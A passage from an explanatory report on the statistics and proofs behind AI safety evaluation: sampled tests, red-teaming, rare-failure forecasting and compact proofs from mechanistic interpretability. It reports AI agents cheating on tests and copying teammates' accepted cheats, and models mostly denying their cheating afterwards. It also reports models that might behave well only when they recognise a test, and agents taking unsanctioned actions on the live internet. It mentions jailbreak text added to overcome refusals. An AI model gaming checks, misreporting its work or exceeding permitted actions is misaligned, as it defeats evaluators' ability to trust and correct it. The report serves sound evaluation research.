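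This problem is worse for coarser measures. *AgentAssay* (2026) includes a measure of how many of an agent's tools the tests use, and notes that one trivial call counts as much as many varied ones. A file-deletion tool would count as covered after deleting a single empty file.

Testers can also measure coverage of the instructions instead of the system. Tambon and Chenouard (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, do this for programs that a language model writes from a description. They use the model's attention, which determines how much each word influences how the model processes the others, to estimate how well a test set covers the requirements in the description. Tests chosen this way found over 30% more faults than tests chosen by code coverage. These tests, like tests written from a specification, can only cover requirements that someone wrote down.

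### What counts as a cell

Anyone can read the boundaries of the cells in the bank's code, but a language model has no such boundaries for prompts. Grouping prompts by meaning is the obvious substitute, but the model does not behave uniformly within those groups. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) compared four groups of 200 prompts in Llama-2: ordinary questions, paraphrases of them, harmful requests that the model should refuse, and harmful requests of the same kind with text added to overcome the refusal.

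Ordinary questions and their paraphrases stayed in one cluster of activations throughout the model. Harmful requests with and without the added text started in the same cluster but separated in later layers. Cells based on early layers would therefore mix requests that the model refuses with requests that it answers. Cells based on late layers would be more uniform, but testers can only find out which cell a prompt belongs to by running the model on it, whereas in ordinary code they can tell which branch an input takes from the condition.

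Many safety evaluations rely on a taxonomy of harms. SorryBench, one of the benchmarks that Wei and colleagues used, has over 400 harmful prompts in 44 categories, or about ten per category. A rule that every category needs at least one prompt is a coverage criterion, since it specifies what a test set must include. The rule is useful for finding gaps, because a test set with no prompts about poisons, for example, provides no evidence of how a model responds to them.

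However, the categories in such a taxonomy reflect how people classify harm, not how the model processes requests. Ten refusals in a category support a conclusion about other requests in it only if the model treats them all alike. The Llama-2 experiment shows that it may not, because adding a string of text to a request changed the answer but not the category. Ten hand-picked prompts also can't give a failure rate for the category, because that would require a random sample.

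Evaluators could make the cells smaller by combining the 44 categories with other factors, such as 20 languages, ten disguises (a story or the past tense, for example) and five lengths, which gives 44,000 combinations. Pairwise coverage would need at least 880 prompts, one for each pairing of category and language. But NIST's figures come from conventional software and do not show how many factors a language model's failures involve. Testers might also not think of the right factors, such as a "w" in the word "medicine", which mattered in Ren and colleagues' example.

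## What sampled tests and red-teaming can establish

A developer who cannot prove a model safe can still test it on a random sample of users' prompts and count the failures. This can put an upper limit on how often the model fails, but cannot show that it never does.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and one outcome does not affect the next. It passes a single trial with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. For a 95% upper bound, testers look for the failure rate at which a clean result would occur only one time in twenty:

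(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. For the clean test of 520 prompts described earlier, it gives 0.58% instead of the exact 0.57%.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
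| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 |

Even a very large safety test, with a million trials and no failures, could not rule out 3,000 failures a day in a system that people use a billion times a day. To rule out more than one failure a day, testers would need three billion trials without a failure, as many as the system handles in three days.

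The 95% confidence level means that a system whose failure rate is above the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. A system that passes does not therefore have a 95% chance of being below the bound. If a company tests 100 models that are all too dangerous, up to five can be expected to pass, and any that do are still too dangerous.

### Why testing cannot show ultra-high reliability

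Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. Civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and two papers from 1993 argue that no feasible test can show that software meets such a requirement. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for about 10<sup>10</sup> hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and by the rule of three, a failure-free test would have to last three times as long.

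Butler and Finelli also examined whether a program's record of improvement could replace some of this testing. In one experiment, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed faults. A line fitted to these results reaches the required rate once 23 faults are removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Across the experiment's six programs, the projected time to find the last necessary fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Faults that often cause failures show up first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find.

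Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion in a different way. They imagine an observer who has no initial opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for *t* hours without failing. The observer should give it a probability of t/(t + s) of running for another *s* hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, but the chance of another billion is about one in a million.

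Engineers can also build a reliable system from less reliable parts. If three separately written programs each fail once in a thousand runs, and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion runs. But Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which the gain was much smaller. Different teams make similar mistakes, and an input that is hard for one program is often hard for the others.

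The limit depends on how quickly testers can run the system. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month in use, and testing each input takes a tenth of a second, the same requirement needs only 16 days of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that they never claimed a fixed numerical limit. Cheaper computing has made much larger tests possible, but the main doubt then becomes whether the test setup is faithful to real use and whether the program that judges the answers is correct. A chatbot developer might be able to run three billion conversations, but nobody could read them all, so the result would likewise depend on the software that judged them.

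### Starting from other evidence

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. In Bayesian inference, they express this knowledge by assigning a probability to every possible failure rate, then update these probabilities with the test results. But few assessors can justify a probability for every possible rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the few beliefs they can justify, then calculate the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs.

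*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe. The requirement falls to 69 million miles if assessors are already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver, perhaps because engineers have verified a simple backup system that can always stop it.

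In the worst case, the other 10% of the assessors' belief falls on a failure rate just above the human rate, because an unsafe car with that rate is the most likely to pass the test. It has a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a fatality. The road test therefore only reduces the assessors' doubt from 10% to about 5%, and most of their confidence comes from earlier evidence. If they start with 10% confidence instead of 90%, the car needs 476 million fatality-free miles to reduce their doubt to the same level, more than under the rule of three.

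This method helps when another source provides strong evidence, but it cannot create that evidence. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that a good development process can provide enough of it. If all we know about a process is that it succeeded in all ten previous projects, the expected chance that it will succeed again is 11/12. This is far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. For a language model, strong prior evidence would have to come from the code that restricts the model or from an understanding of how the model works.

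### What a clean sample takes for granted

The rule of three gives a bound for real use only under four premises:

- The trials resemble the situations that the system meets in use.
- The outcome of one trial does not change the chance of failure in another.
- The testers recognise every failure.
- The system does not behave differently because it is in a test.

A comparison between models in fixed scenarios is easier to support, because it makes no claim about other situations. Suppose two models each complete a few hundred runs across the same 25 scenarios, and one cheats in 1% of its runs and the other in 60%. That difference is much too large to be chance, so it would be solid evidence that the second model cheats more often in those scenarios.

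Smaller differences between models are harder to establish by sampling. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports results from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. If the runs were independent, each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The results therefore do not show whether GPT-5.4 cheats more than GPT-5.5, but they suggest that it cheats more than Claude 4.7 Opus.

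Supporting a claim about tasks in general takes many scenarios, not just many runs. Suppose testers drew 25 scenarios at random from everything a model does, and the model never cheated. It could still cheat every time in up to 11% of all scenarios. Running each sampled scenario a thousand times would not lower this figure, because the runs would contain no information about the scenarios the testers did not draw.

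### When use differs from the test

Past tests can lose much of their value after even a modest change of surroundings. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a car drives 69 million clean miles in one city and then moves to another. The car needs no further testing if the assessors are certain that the new city is no more dangerous, another 19 million miles if they are 99% confident, and 170 million if they are only 80% confident. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes counting earlier miles in part, instead of accepting or discarding all of them.

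*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* found that rewording a request, without any attempt to trick the model, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

Another common change is to put an agent into a team after testing it alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could also see its teammates' submitted code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

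The model's weights were the same in both cases. Other models reacted similarly. When one accepted cheat was visible instead of none, gpt-4.1 cheated in 86% of cases rather than 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra in 58% rather than 17%. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats still cheated.

A tester who knew only the 7% figure might expect about one cheater in a team of 16. If the agents acted independently at first, there would be a 69% chance that at least one cheated. Once the automatic check accepted that cheat, most of the others might copy it. The 7% figure would then be accurate for single agents but would predict the team's behavior very poorly.

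The effect does not always occur. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it saw an accepted cheat, which puts its cheating rate in that situation below about 3.5%. In Vaid's experiments with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on another. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the 94% is not an estimate for agent teams in general.

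### Clustered failures and missed failures

Vaid's teams also show why trials may not be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes other reasons failures can cluster. A self-driving car may make several mistakes in a row when driving conditions suddenly change, and a program that fails once may corrupt its own memory and keep failing. A million correlated trials can therefore provide far less information than a million independent ones.

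Salako and Zhao calculated how much the assumption of independence affects an assessment. In some cases it does no harm, while in others it makes the assessment too optimistic. They also found cases where a clean record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. Isolated failures are evidence that failures do not cluster, but a clean record could also come from a system that alternates between long good periods and long bad ones and was tested during a good one.

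Testers must also notice the failures. If they recognise only half of them, a million clean trials count as half a million, and the bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If they never recognise a certain kind of failure, such as deliberately mediocre work, no number of trials can bound how often it happens.

Cheating is easy to miss because it can look like success. In a typical cybersecurity test, a model must find a hidden piece of text, and a program checks only whether the text is correct. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations and warns that a model may seem to have an ability when it has only exploited a weakness in the task. Most models did not admit to cheating when testers asked them afterwards. NIST used an automatic tool to search the records of earlier evaluations for cheating, and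 people confirmed each successful case it flagged. The tool may have missed other cases, so NIST presents its figures as the cheating detected rather than the models' true rates.

Records can also contain too little detail. The safety monitor of a self-driving car can fail by braking when there is no danger or by not braking when there is. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that if a log records only that a failure occurred, and not which kind, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the log cautiously. Some failures are hard to classify afterwards. When the monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, engineers need a simulation to estimate whether the car would have crashed without braking.

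### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, undermines sampling if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 99.9% of tests and never sabotages those, but would sabotage some real tasks. In 10,000 trials, it would mistake only about ten for real tasks. If testers see no sabotage, they can conclude only that the model sabotages fewer than about 30% of real tasks, whereas applying the rule of three to all 10,000 trials would give 0.03%. To correct the bound, testers would need to know how many tests the model recognised, and what it writes may not reveal all of them.

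An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is to find out what a model believed. AISI had given AI agents internet access and turned off their safeguards to test them on cybersecurity tasks. According to its technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the agents' 122 attempts included 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet, with no known harm. In its account of the incident, AISI could not say for certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario.

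Testers could replay such a situation and tell the model that the target is a real person who has nothing to do with the test. If the model attacked just as often, this would count against the idea that it attacks only when it thinks nobody real is involved. But the model might not believe the testers.

Comparisons between older and newer models would also be hard to interpret. If a newer model attacked less often in such a replay, but more of its outputs included statements that it was being tested, it might be safer, better at recognising tests, or both. The lower attack rate alone would not show how much of the improvement would remain in real use.

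### What red-teaming adds

A random sample mostly contains ordinary cases, while red-teamers try the inputs that seem most likely to cause trouble. The security company Gray Swan (2025) describes a month-long public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 language models to carry out 44 kinds of harmful behaviour. They succeeded 62,000 times. Each success disproves the claim that a model never carries out that behaviour and gives the developer a concrete failure to study.

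About 3.4% of the attempts succeeded, but this is not the rate at which the models fail in ordinary use, where users are not trying to break them. It also understates the risk from a persistent attacker. If every attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes this as a general trade-off. Automated red-teaming concentrates on prompts that elicit failures, so it finds severe failures but loses information about how probable they are. Testing with a fixed sample of prompts keeps that information but rarely finds severe failures.

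When a search for a weakness finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find the weakness if it existed. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has a certain weakness. If their search would detect an existing weakness 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to 9%. If the detection rate is 20%, the probability falls only to 44%. A report that "red-teaming found no failures" therefore means little unless it also includes evidence of what the red team can find.

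Developers can get such evidence by planting weaknesses in a copy of the model and counting how many the red team finds. The competition provides another kind, because a new model that withstood the same participants for a month would have survived a search that had succeeded against other models thousands of times. Both kinds apply only to weaknesses like those the search has found before. For example, a search that works well on disguised requests may still miss a secret phrase that someone has trained the model to respond to.

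A single refusal is weak evidence that a model will always refuse, and repeating the same request can be an effective way to find harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested 313 harmful requests without trying to trick the models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests led to at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

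### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

A prompt that leads to a harmful answer once in a million tries looks safe in an ordinary test. But its small probability is still informative, because other prompts from the same source may have larger ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test.

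They measure the probability of a harmful answer for each test prompt and look at how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. They assume that, for each tenfold increase in prompts, the logarithm of this probability shrinks by a constant factor. The table shows a simplified example with invented numbers:

| Number of prompts | Highest probability of a harmful answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
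| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The exponent falls by a third between the first two rows, from 6 to 4. Two more drops of a third give 2.67 and 1.78, which correspond to the two forecasts. Jones and colleagues fit their line to the ten highest values in the test instead of only two points.

The experiments used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of failure for any prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The prompts asked Claude models how to make dangerous substances, and in most experiments a failure meant one particular harmful sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts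 were very far off. This is accurate enough to warn a developer of a likely problem, but not to show that a model meets a strict limit.

The forecasts depend on how the most dangerous prompts are distributed, which is called the tail. Extreme value theory gives reasons to expect the pattern that Jones and colleagues use, but it does not guarantee that a test of 1,000 prompts reaches far enough into the tail to show it. If one prompt in a million works for a different reason, such as an unusual character that disrupts the model's safety training, the ten highest values in the test may not reflect it. Jones and colleagues also assume that prompts in deployment come from the same source as those in the test, and they warn that attackers may adapt. They checked forecasts for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, but a billion prompts is a million times larger than a test of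 1,000.

Later work has made it possible to measure small probabilities with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* does this with importance sampling. The method alters a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, samples from the altered model and corrects for the change. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer once in ten tries and the original gives it once in 100,000, each appearance counts as a ten-thousandth of a failure. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The paper compares its estimates with 10,000 direct samples per request, which are too few to check probabilities much smaller than one in 10,000.

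The correction works only for answers that the altered model produces. If the original model gives two kinds of harmful answer and the altered model almost never gives the second, most samples will miss it and the estimate will be too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that estimates can collapse even when the altered model fails much more often overall. Other researchers try to deduce such probabilities from a model's weights instead of sampling its answers.

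Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare failure using only a model's answers. They define a random source of prompts and approach the failure in stages. To estimate how often a model writes an extremely long answer, they first select the prompts with the longest answers, say the top tenth. They then generate similar prompts whose answers are at least as long as the shortest in that group, select the top tenth of these, and repeat. If, after three such stages, a quarter of the answers exceed the length that counts as a failure, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25, or one in 4,000. The method needed as few as 200 answers per estimate and found excessively long answers in all 12 models tested.

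However, the prompts come from a mathematical procedure that strings tokens together, and the estimated probabilities varied greatly when the researchers changed this procedure. Eshra and colleagues therefore recommend using the figures to compare models under identical conditions and do not treat them as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

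## Explanations that replace enumeration in a proof

A model could pass any number of random tests and still fail on an untested prompt. For the filter with five approved commands, a programmer can rule this out by reading the code, because every command must pass the same comparison. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability attempt something similar for neural networks by working out from the weights what procedure a network follows. In a few cases, all involving very small networks, they have turned the result into a proof that covers untested inputs.

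### What counts as a structural explanation

A structural explanation of a behaviour meets three conditions:

- Its premises describe parts of the system, such as lines of code or weights.
- The behaviour follows from these premises across the whole domain, including inputs nobody has run.
- People can check the premises by inspecting the system, without running it on every input.

A summary of observed behaviour, such as "the model recognised all 500 apples in the test", fails the first condition because it describes only outputs. A plausible story mentions parts of the system but doesn't show that they produce the behaviour. An example is "the model refuses harmful requests because it has a unit that detects harm". The refusals follow only if the unit responds to every harmful request and nothing later in the network overrides it.

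*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) argues that when exhaustive testing is infeasible, people need to know how a system's parts work together to anticipate what it will do with new inputs. Its example is the image model CLIP, which classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness. Researchers who looked inside the model found units that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to explain and to predict for other objects. This explanation is still not a proof, because the existence of these units does not determine which labels will fool the model.

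Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, require a mechanistic explanation to be about the network itself, refer to real parts of it, trace a step-by-step chain of causes and make testable predictions. They warn that some plausible explanations are complete confabulations. An explanation can meet all four requirements and still fail to cover some inputs, so a safety claim about a whole domain also needs the second condition listed above.

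### A circuit that is always true

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, describes a small example circuit in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. The circuit takes eight true-or-false inputs and combines them with AND, OR and NOT gates. Its top and bottom halves each receive all eight inputs, and a final OR gate joins their results. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

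Trying all 256 inputs proves that the circuit always outputs TRUE, but it doesn't explain why. The bottom half of the circuit is a copy of the top half with every input reversed and the AND and OR gates swapped. By De Morgan's laws, these changes reverse the result. For example, "A and B" is true exactly when "not A or not B" is false. One half is therefore always TRUE when the other is FALSE, so the OR gate that combines them always outputs TRUE.

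ARC uses a method it calls surprise accounting to measure how much an explanation achieves. Surprise is counted in bits, and one bit corresponds to one coin toss that happened to come out right. The total includes both the coincidences that the explanation points out and those that remain once someone knows the explanation.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
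|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could equally have been FALSE, so finding them all TRUE is as surprising as 256 heads in a row. Specifying that the final gate is an OR takes one bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times out of four, which reduces the surprise of each output from 1 bit to about 0.415.

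The pattern of NOT gates consists of 15 matches between the halves. It raises the chance of TRUE only from 75% to 78.125%, so it reduces what is left to explain by barely more than it adds to the explanation. But it is essential, because the last step works only in combination with it. That step adds seven more matches, one for each pair of gates, and leaves nothing unexplained.

Only the last explanation is a proof. Someone who accepts De Morgan's laws can establish with 23 comparisons, instead of 256 trials, that the circuit always outputs TRUE. The advantage grows quickly with the number of inputs. A circuit of the same design with 100 inputs would need 299 comparisons instead of about 10<sup>30</sup> trials.

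Some behaviour has no explanation shorter than a list of its outputs. Suppose someone builds a circuit whose output for each of the 256 inputs was set by a coin toss. The outputs follow no pattern, so the best explanation is the list. ARC applies the same reasoning to a neural network that has memorised facts, and counts a lookup table as a good enough explanation if no other has a lower total surprise. For such behaviour, checking every entry is the only way to prove a rule about the outputs, however well researchers understand the network.

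### Finding the largest of four numbers

An explanation of a trained network is rarely as neat as De Morgan's laws, because nobody designed the network's weights to match a pattern. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tests whether such explanations can still shorten a proof. A compact proof is a proof about a model's behaviour that is much shorter than one that runs the model on every input.

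Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has a single layer and 8,320 weights. There are only 64<sup>4</sup> = 16,777,216 possible sequences, so they could test them all and compare every proof's result with the model's true accuracy. On average, the models answered 99.92% of the sequences correctly.

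Gross and colleagues developed 102 proof strategies, each of which gives a guaranteed minimum for a model's accuracy. According to the slides of Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), each proof has two parts. The first is an argument that a certain computation never overstates the accuracy of any model of this kind. The second is a record of that computation for one model. Almost all of the length is in the second part, so the number of arithmetic operations is a good measure of the proof's length.

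| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2<sup>47</sup>, or 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2<sup>25</sup>, or 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2<sup>21</sup>, or 2 million | 70.2% |

The brute-force proof works by enumeration. The work in the cubic proof grows with the cube of the number of possible values, here 64, and the work in the sub-cubic proof grows even more slowly. The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points.

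The cubic proof also works where enumeration is impossible in practice. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2<sup>148</sup> operations, roughly 2<sup>70</sup> times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

These figures do not depend on a sample because the proof divides all possible sequences into groups and handles each group separately. If users send some kinds of sequence more often than others, an engineer can give those groups more weight and calculate a new guarantee. However, the proofs treat the model's arithmetic as exact, and Gross and colleagues leave rounding errors to future work.

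### How splitting the model shortens the proof

An explanation of how the models work lets the proof check fewer cases. Attention is the part of a transformer that determines how strongly each item in a sequence influences the result. In these models, a number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. If the largest number in a sequence is 40 and another is 30, the 40 receives more than 200,000 times as much attention as the 30. The model then copies whatever it attends to.

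Three paths through the network contribute to the answer:

- The attention path determines how much attention each number receives, given the last number in the sequence.
- The copying path determines which answers a number favours when it receives attention.
- The direct path carries the last number straight to the output, where it has little effect.

Each path depends on only two numbers at a time, so a table with 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries describes it completely. Three such tables, plus about 500 entries for the effects of position, replace the roughly one billion output values the brute-force proof calculates. The prover computes the tables once, then looks up and combines their entries instead of running the whole network for every sequence.

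A second step reduces the number of sequences the proof has to check. The attention part of the model produces a weighted average, so a mix of two distracting numbers cannot cause a larger error than the worse of the two would alone. Take the sequence 12, 7, 40, 25. If the model outputs 40 for every sequence that ends in 25 and contains only one other number besides 40, such as 12, 12, 40, 25 or 7, 7, 40, 25, it also outputs 40 for the original. The proof therefore has to consider only three values at once: the largest number, the last number and one other. It also assumes the least favourable order, so it does not have to check each order separately.

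Such assumptions reduce accuracy. The cubic proof leaves 4.7% of the sequences unsettled, or about 790,000, although the models get only about 13,000 wrong. The sub-cubic proof goes further and no longer handles each third number separately. It treats every number well below the largest as if it were the most harmful such number, and counts many sequences with two close numbers as wrong without checking them.

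Understanding how the paths are related can recover part of the loss. Two paths can depend on the same number, and taking the worst case of each path separately discards that information, just as interval arithmetic does when two units share an input. Gross and colleagues reduce the loss by moving the average effect of a shared number from one path to the other before they take the worst cases. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof uses about the same number of operations but guarantees only 34.9%, half as much.

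### Errors that follow no pattern

The account of attention is only approximately true. Attention depends mainly on a number's size, but small deviations remain, and Gross and colleagues found no pattern in them. They call these structureless errors and regard them as the main obstacle to compact proofs.

If each of 100 terms is +1 or −1 at random, their sum is usually within 20 of zero. But someone who does not know the signs can only prove that it is within 100 of zero. A neural network multiplies and adds many such terms, and errors that nearly cancel in practice can all add up in the worst case.

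The models calculate attention scores by multiplying four matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. For one model, Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from the matrices and calculated how far the remaining errors could shift one score relative to another:

| Method | Largest possible shift |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and look at the result | 1.85 |
| Multiply some of them and assume the worst about the rest | 5.67 |
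| Multiply none of them, but use the details of each matrix | 97 |
| Multiply none of them and use only the overall size of each | 2,732 |

On this scale, the scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, so the real errors are too small to make the model prefer a 39 to a 40. A limit of 97 does not rule out the model preferring a number 13 lower, and a limit of 2,732 is too large to rule out any such preference. When Gross and colleagues replaced the second method with a version of the third in an otherwise similar proof, the guaranteed accuracy for this model fell from 64% to 29%.

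Multiplying four small matrices is easy, but it calculates the behaviour instead of explaining it, and it becomes impractical in large networks. Additional layers make the problem worse because each layer's worst case becomes the input to the next. If every layer made the limit ten times too loose, ten layers would make it ten billion times too loose. Topos Institute's slides list this exponential growth as an open problem.

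AI systems now write very long proofs about software and could probably do much of the work here too, but they can't find a short proof if none exists. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why errors don't build up across layers, other than that they happen to cancel. In response, ARC has given up on proofs for large networks and is looking for well-founded estimates instead.

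### Two explanations of the same network

Compact proofs can also show when an explanation is merely plausible. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that receive two reorderings of five objects and must name the single reordering equivalent to applying one and then the other. Five objects can be arranged in 120 ways, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

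Earlier researchers had published two conflicting explanations of such networks. According to one, individual units sort the reorderings into sets called cosets. Its proponents had supported it by altering parts of a network and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, and the results again appeared to support it. The interventions therefore could not distinguish a correct explanation from an incorrect one.

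Wu and colleagues found additional structure that connects the two explanations and used it in a proof:

1. They build an idealised network that follows their explanation exactly.
2. The idealised network is so symmetrical that running it once shows by how much the correct answer wins for every input.
3. They calculate how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. If the correct answer wins by more than this difference, the real network also gives the correct answer.

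They applied the method to 100 networks with one hidden layer. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks and almost no accuracy for about half. A proof based on the coset explanation guaranteed nothing for any of the networks.

When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks without a useful guarantee, they found that many did not work as the explanation described. Some were missing units from what should have been a complete set. A failed proof does not refute an explanation, though, because the researchers may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions when turning the explanation into a proof. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the coset explanation contains real observations about the networks.

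### Opening up the middle layer

The models that find the largest number lack a layer of ReLU units between attention and output, a component that makes up much of most language models. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained such a layer, with 512 units, in small transformers that add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 59. Earlier work had described the layer's inputs and outputs, but had established the connection between them only by trying all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

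These networks represent numbers as points on a circle, like hours on a clock face. To add two numbers, they average the two corresponding points, and the direction of the midpoint corresponds to half the sum. The middle layer then has to double the angle. Yip and colleagues found that it does this in roughly the way one approximates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, with each unit contributing one rectangle.

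This explanation let Yip and colleagues bound the layer's error without trying every pair, in time proportional to the number of weights. In the network they studied most closely, the proven bounds ranged from 48% to 70% of the typical value, while the actual errors were between 3% and 5%. The proof shows that the explanation captures something real, but the bounds are far too loose to guarantee correct sums. They say the bounds are loose because they could not efficiently calculate how gaps between rectangles in one place offset overlaps in another.

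### Proven circuits in image classifiers

Another approach starts from a circuit, which in mechanistic interpretability is a subset of a network's components that supposedly produces a certain behaviour on its own. Researchers usually find circuits by switching off other components and checking on a sample of inputs that the output hardly changes.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a proof instead of testing a sample of inputs. They place the full network and the circuit side by side, give both the same input, and use the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that their outputs stay close for every input in a range around given images. They remove one component at a time and leave it out only if the proof still succeeds.

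The tests covered four image tasks, including handwritten digits and traffic signs, and used small networks of the kind found in verification competitions. Circuits found by sampling matched the full network throughout the range in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. The proven circuits always matched it and were only slightly larger. For small colour photographs, they had about 19 components instead of 16. But finding a proven circuit took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for sampling.

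The guarantee is local, like most proofs about image classifiers. It also establishes which components are sufficient but doesn't explain what they do. A circuit of 19 components is easier to study than a whole network, but researchers still have to work out why it produces its outputs.

Even finding the smallest circuit can be difficult. In a toy example by Hadad and colleagues, three components together produce the right output, but two of them cancel each other out. Removing only one of those two breaks the circuit, while removing both leaves a single component that still produces the right output. A search that removes one component at a time would therefore stop too early and keep the two unneeded components.

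### Exceptions to a short explanation

A common objection to short explanations is that they leave out the exceptions, which are often what matters for safety. In these studies, for example, "the model copies the number it attends to" is a good description of the models that find the largest number, but copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6. Only 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences consist entirely of such numbers, so the exception hardly affects average accuracy, but it could affect every answer for a user who sends only small numbers.

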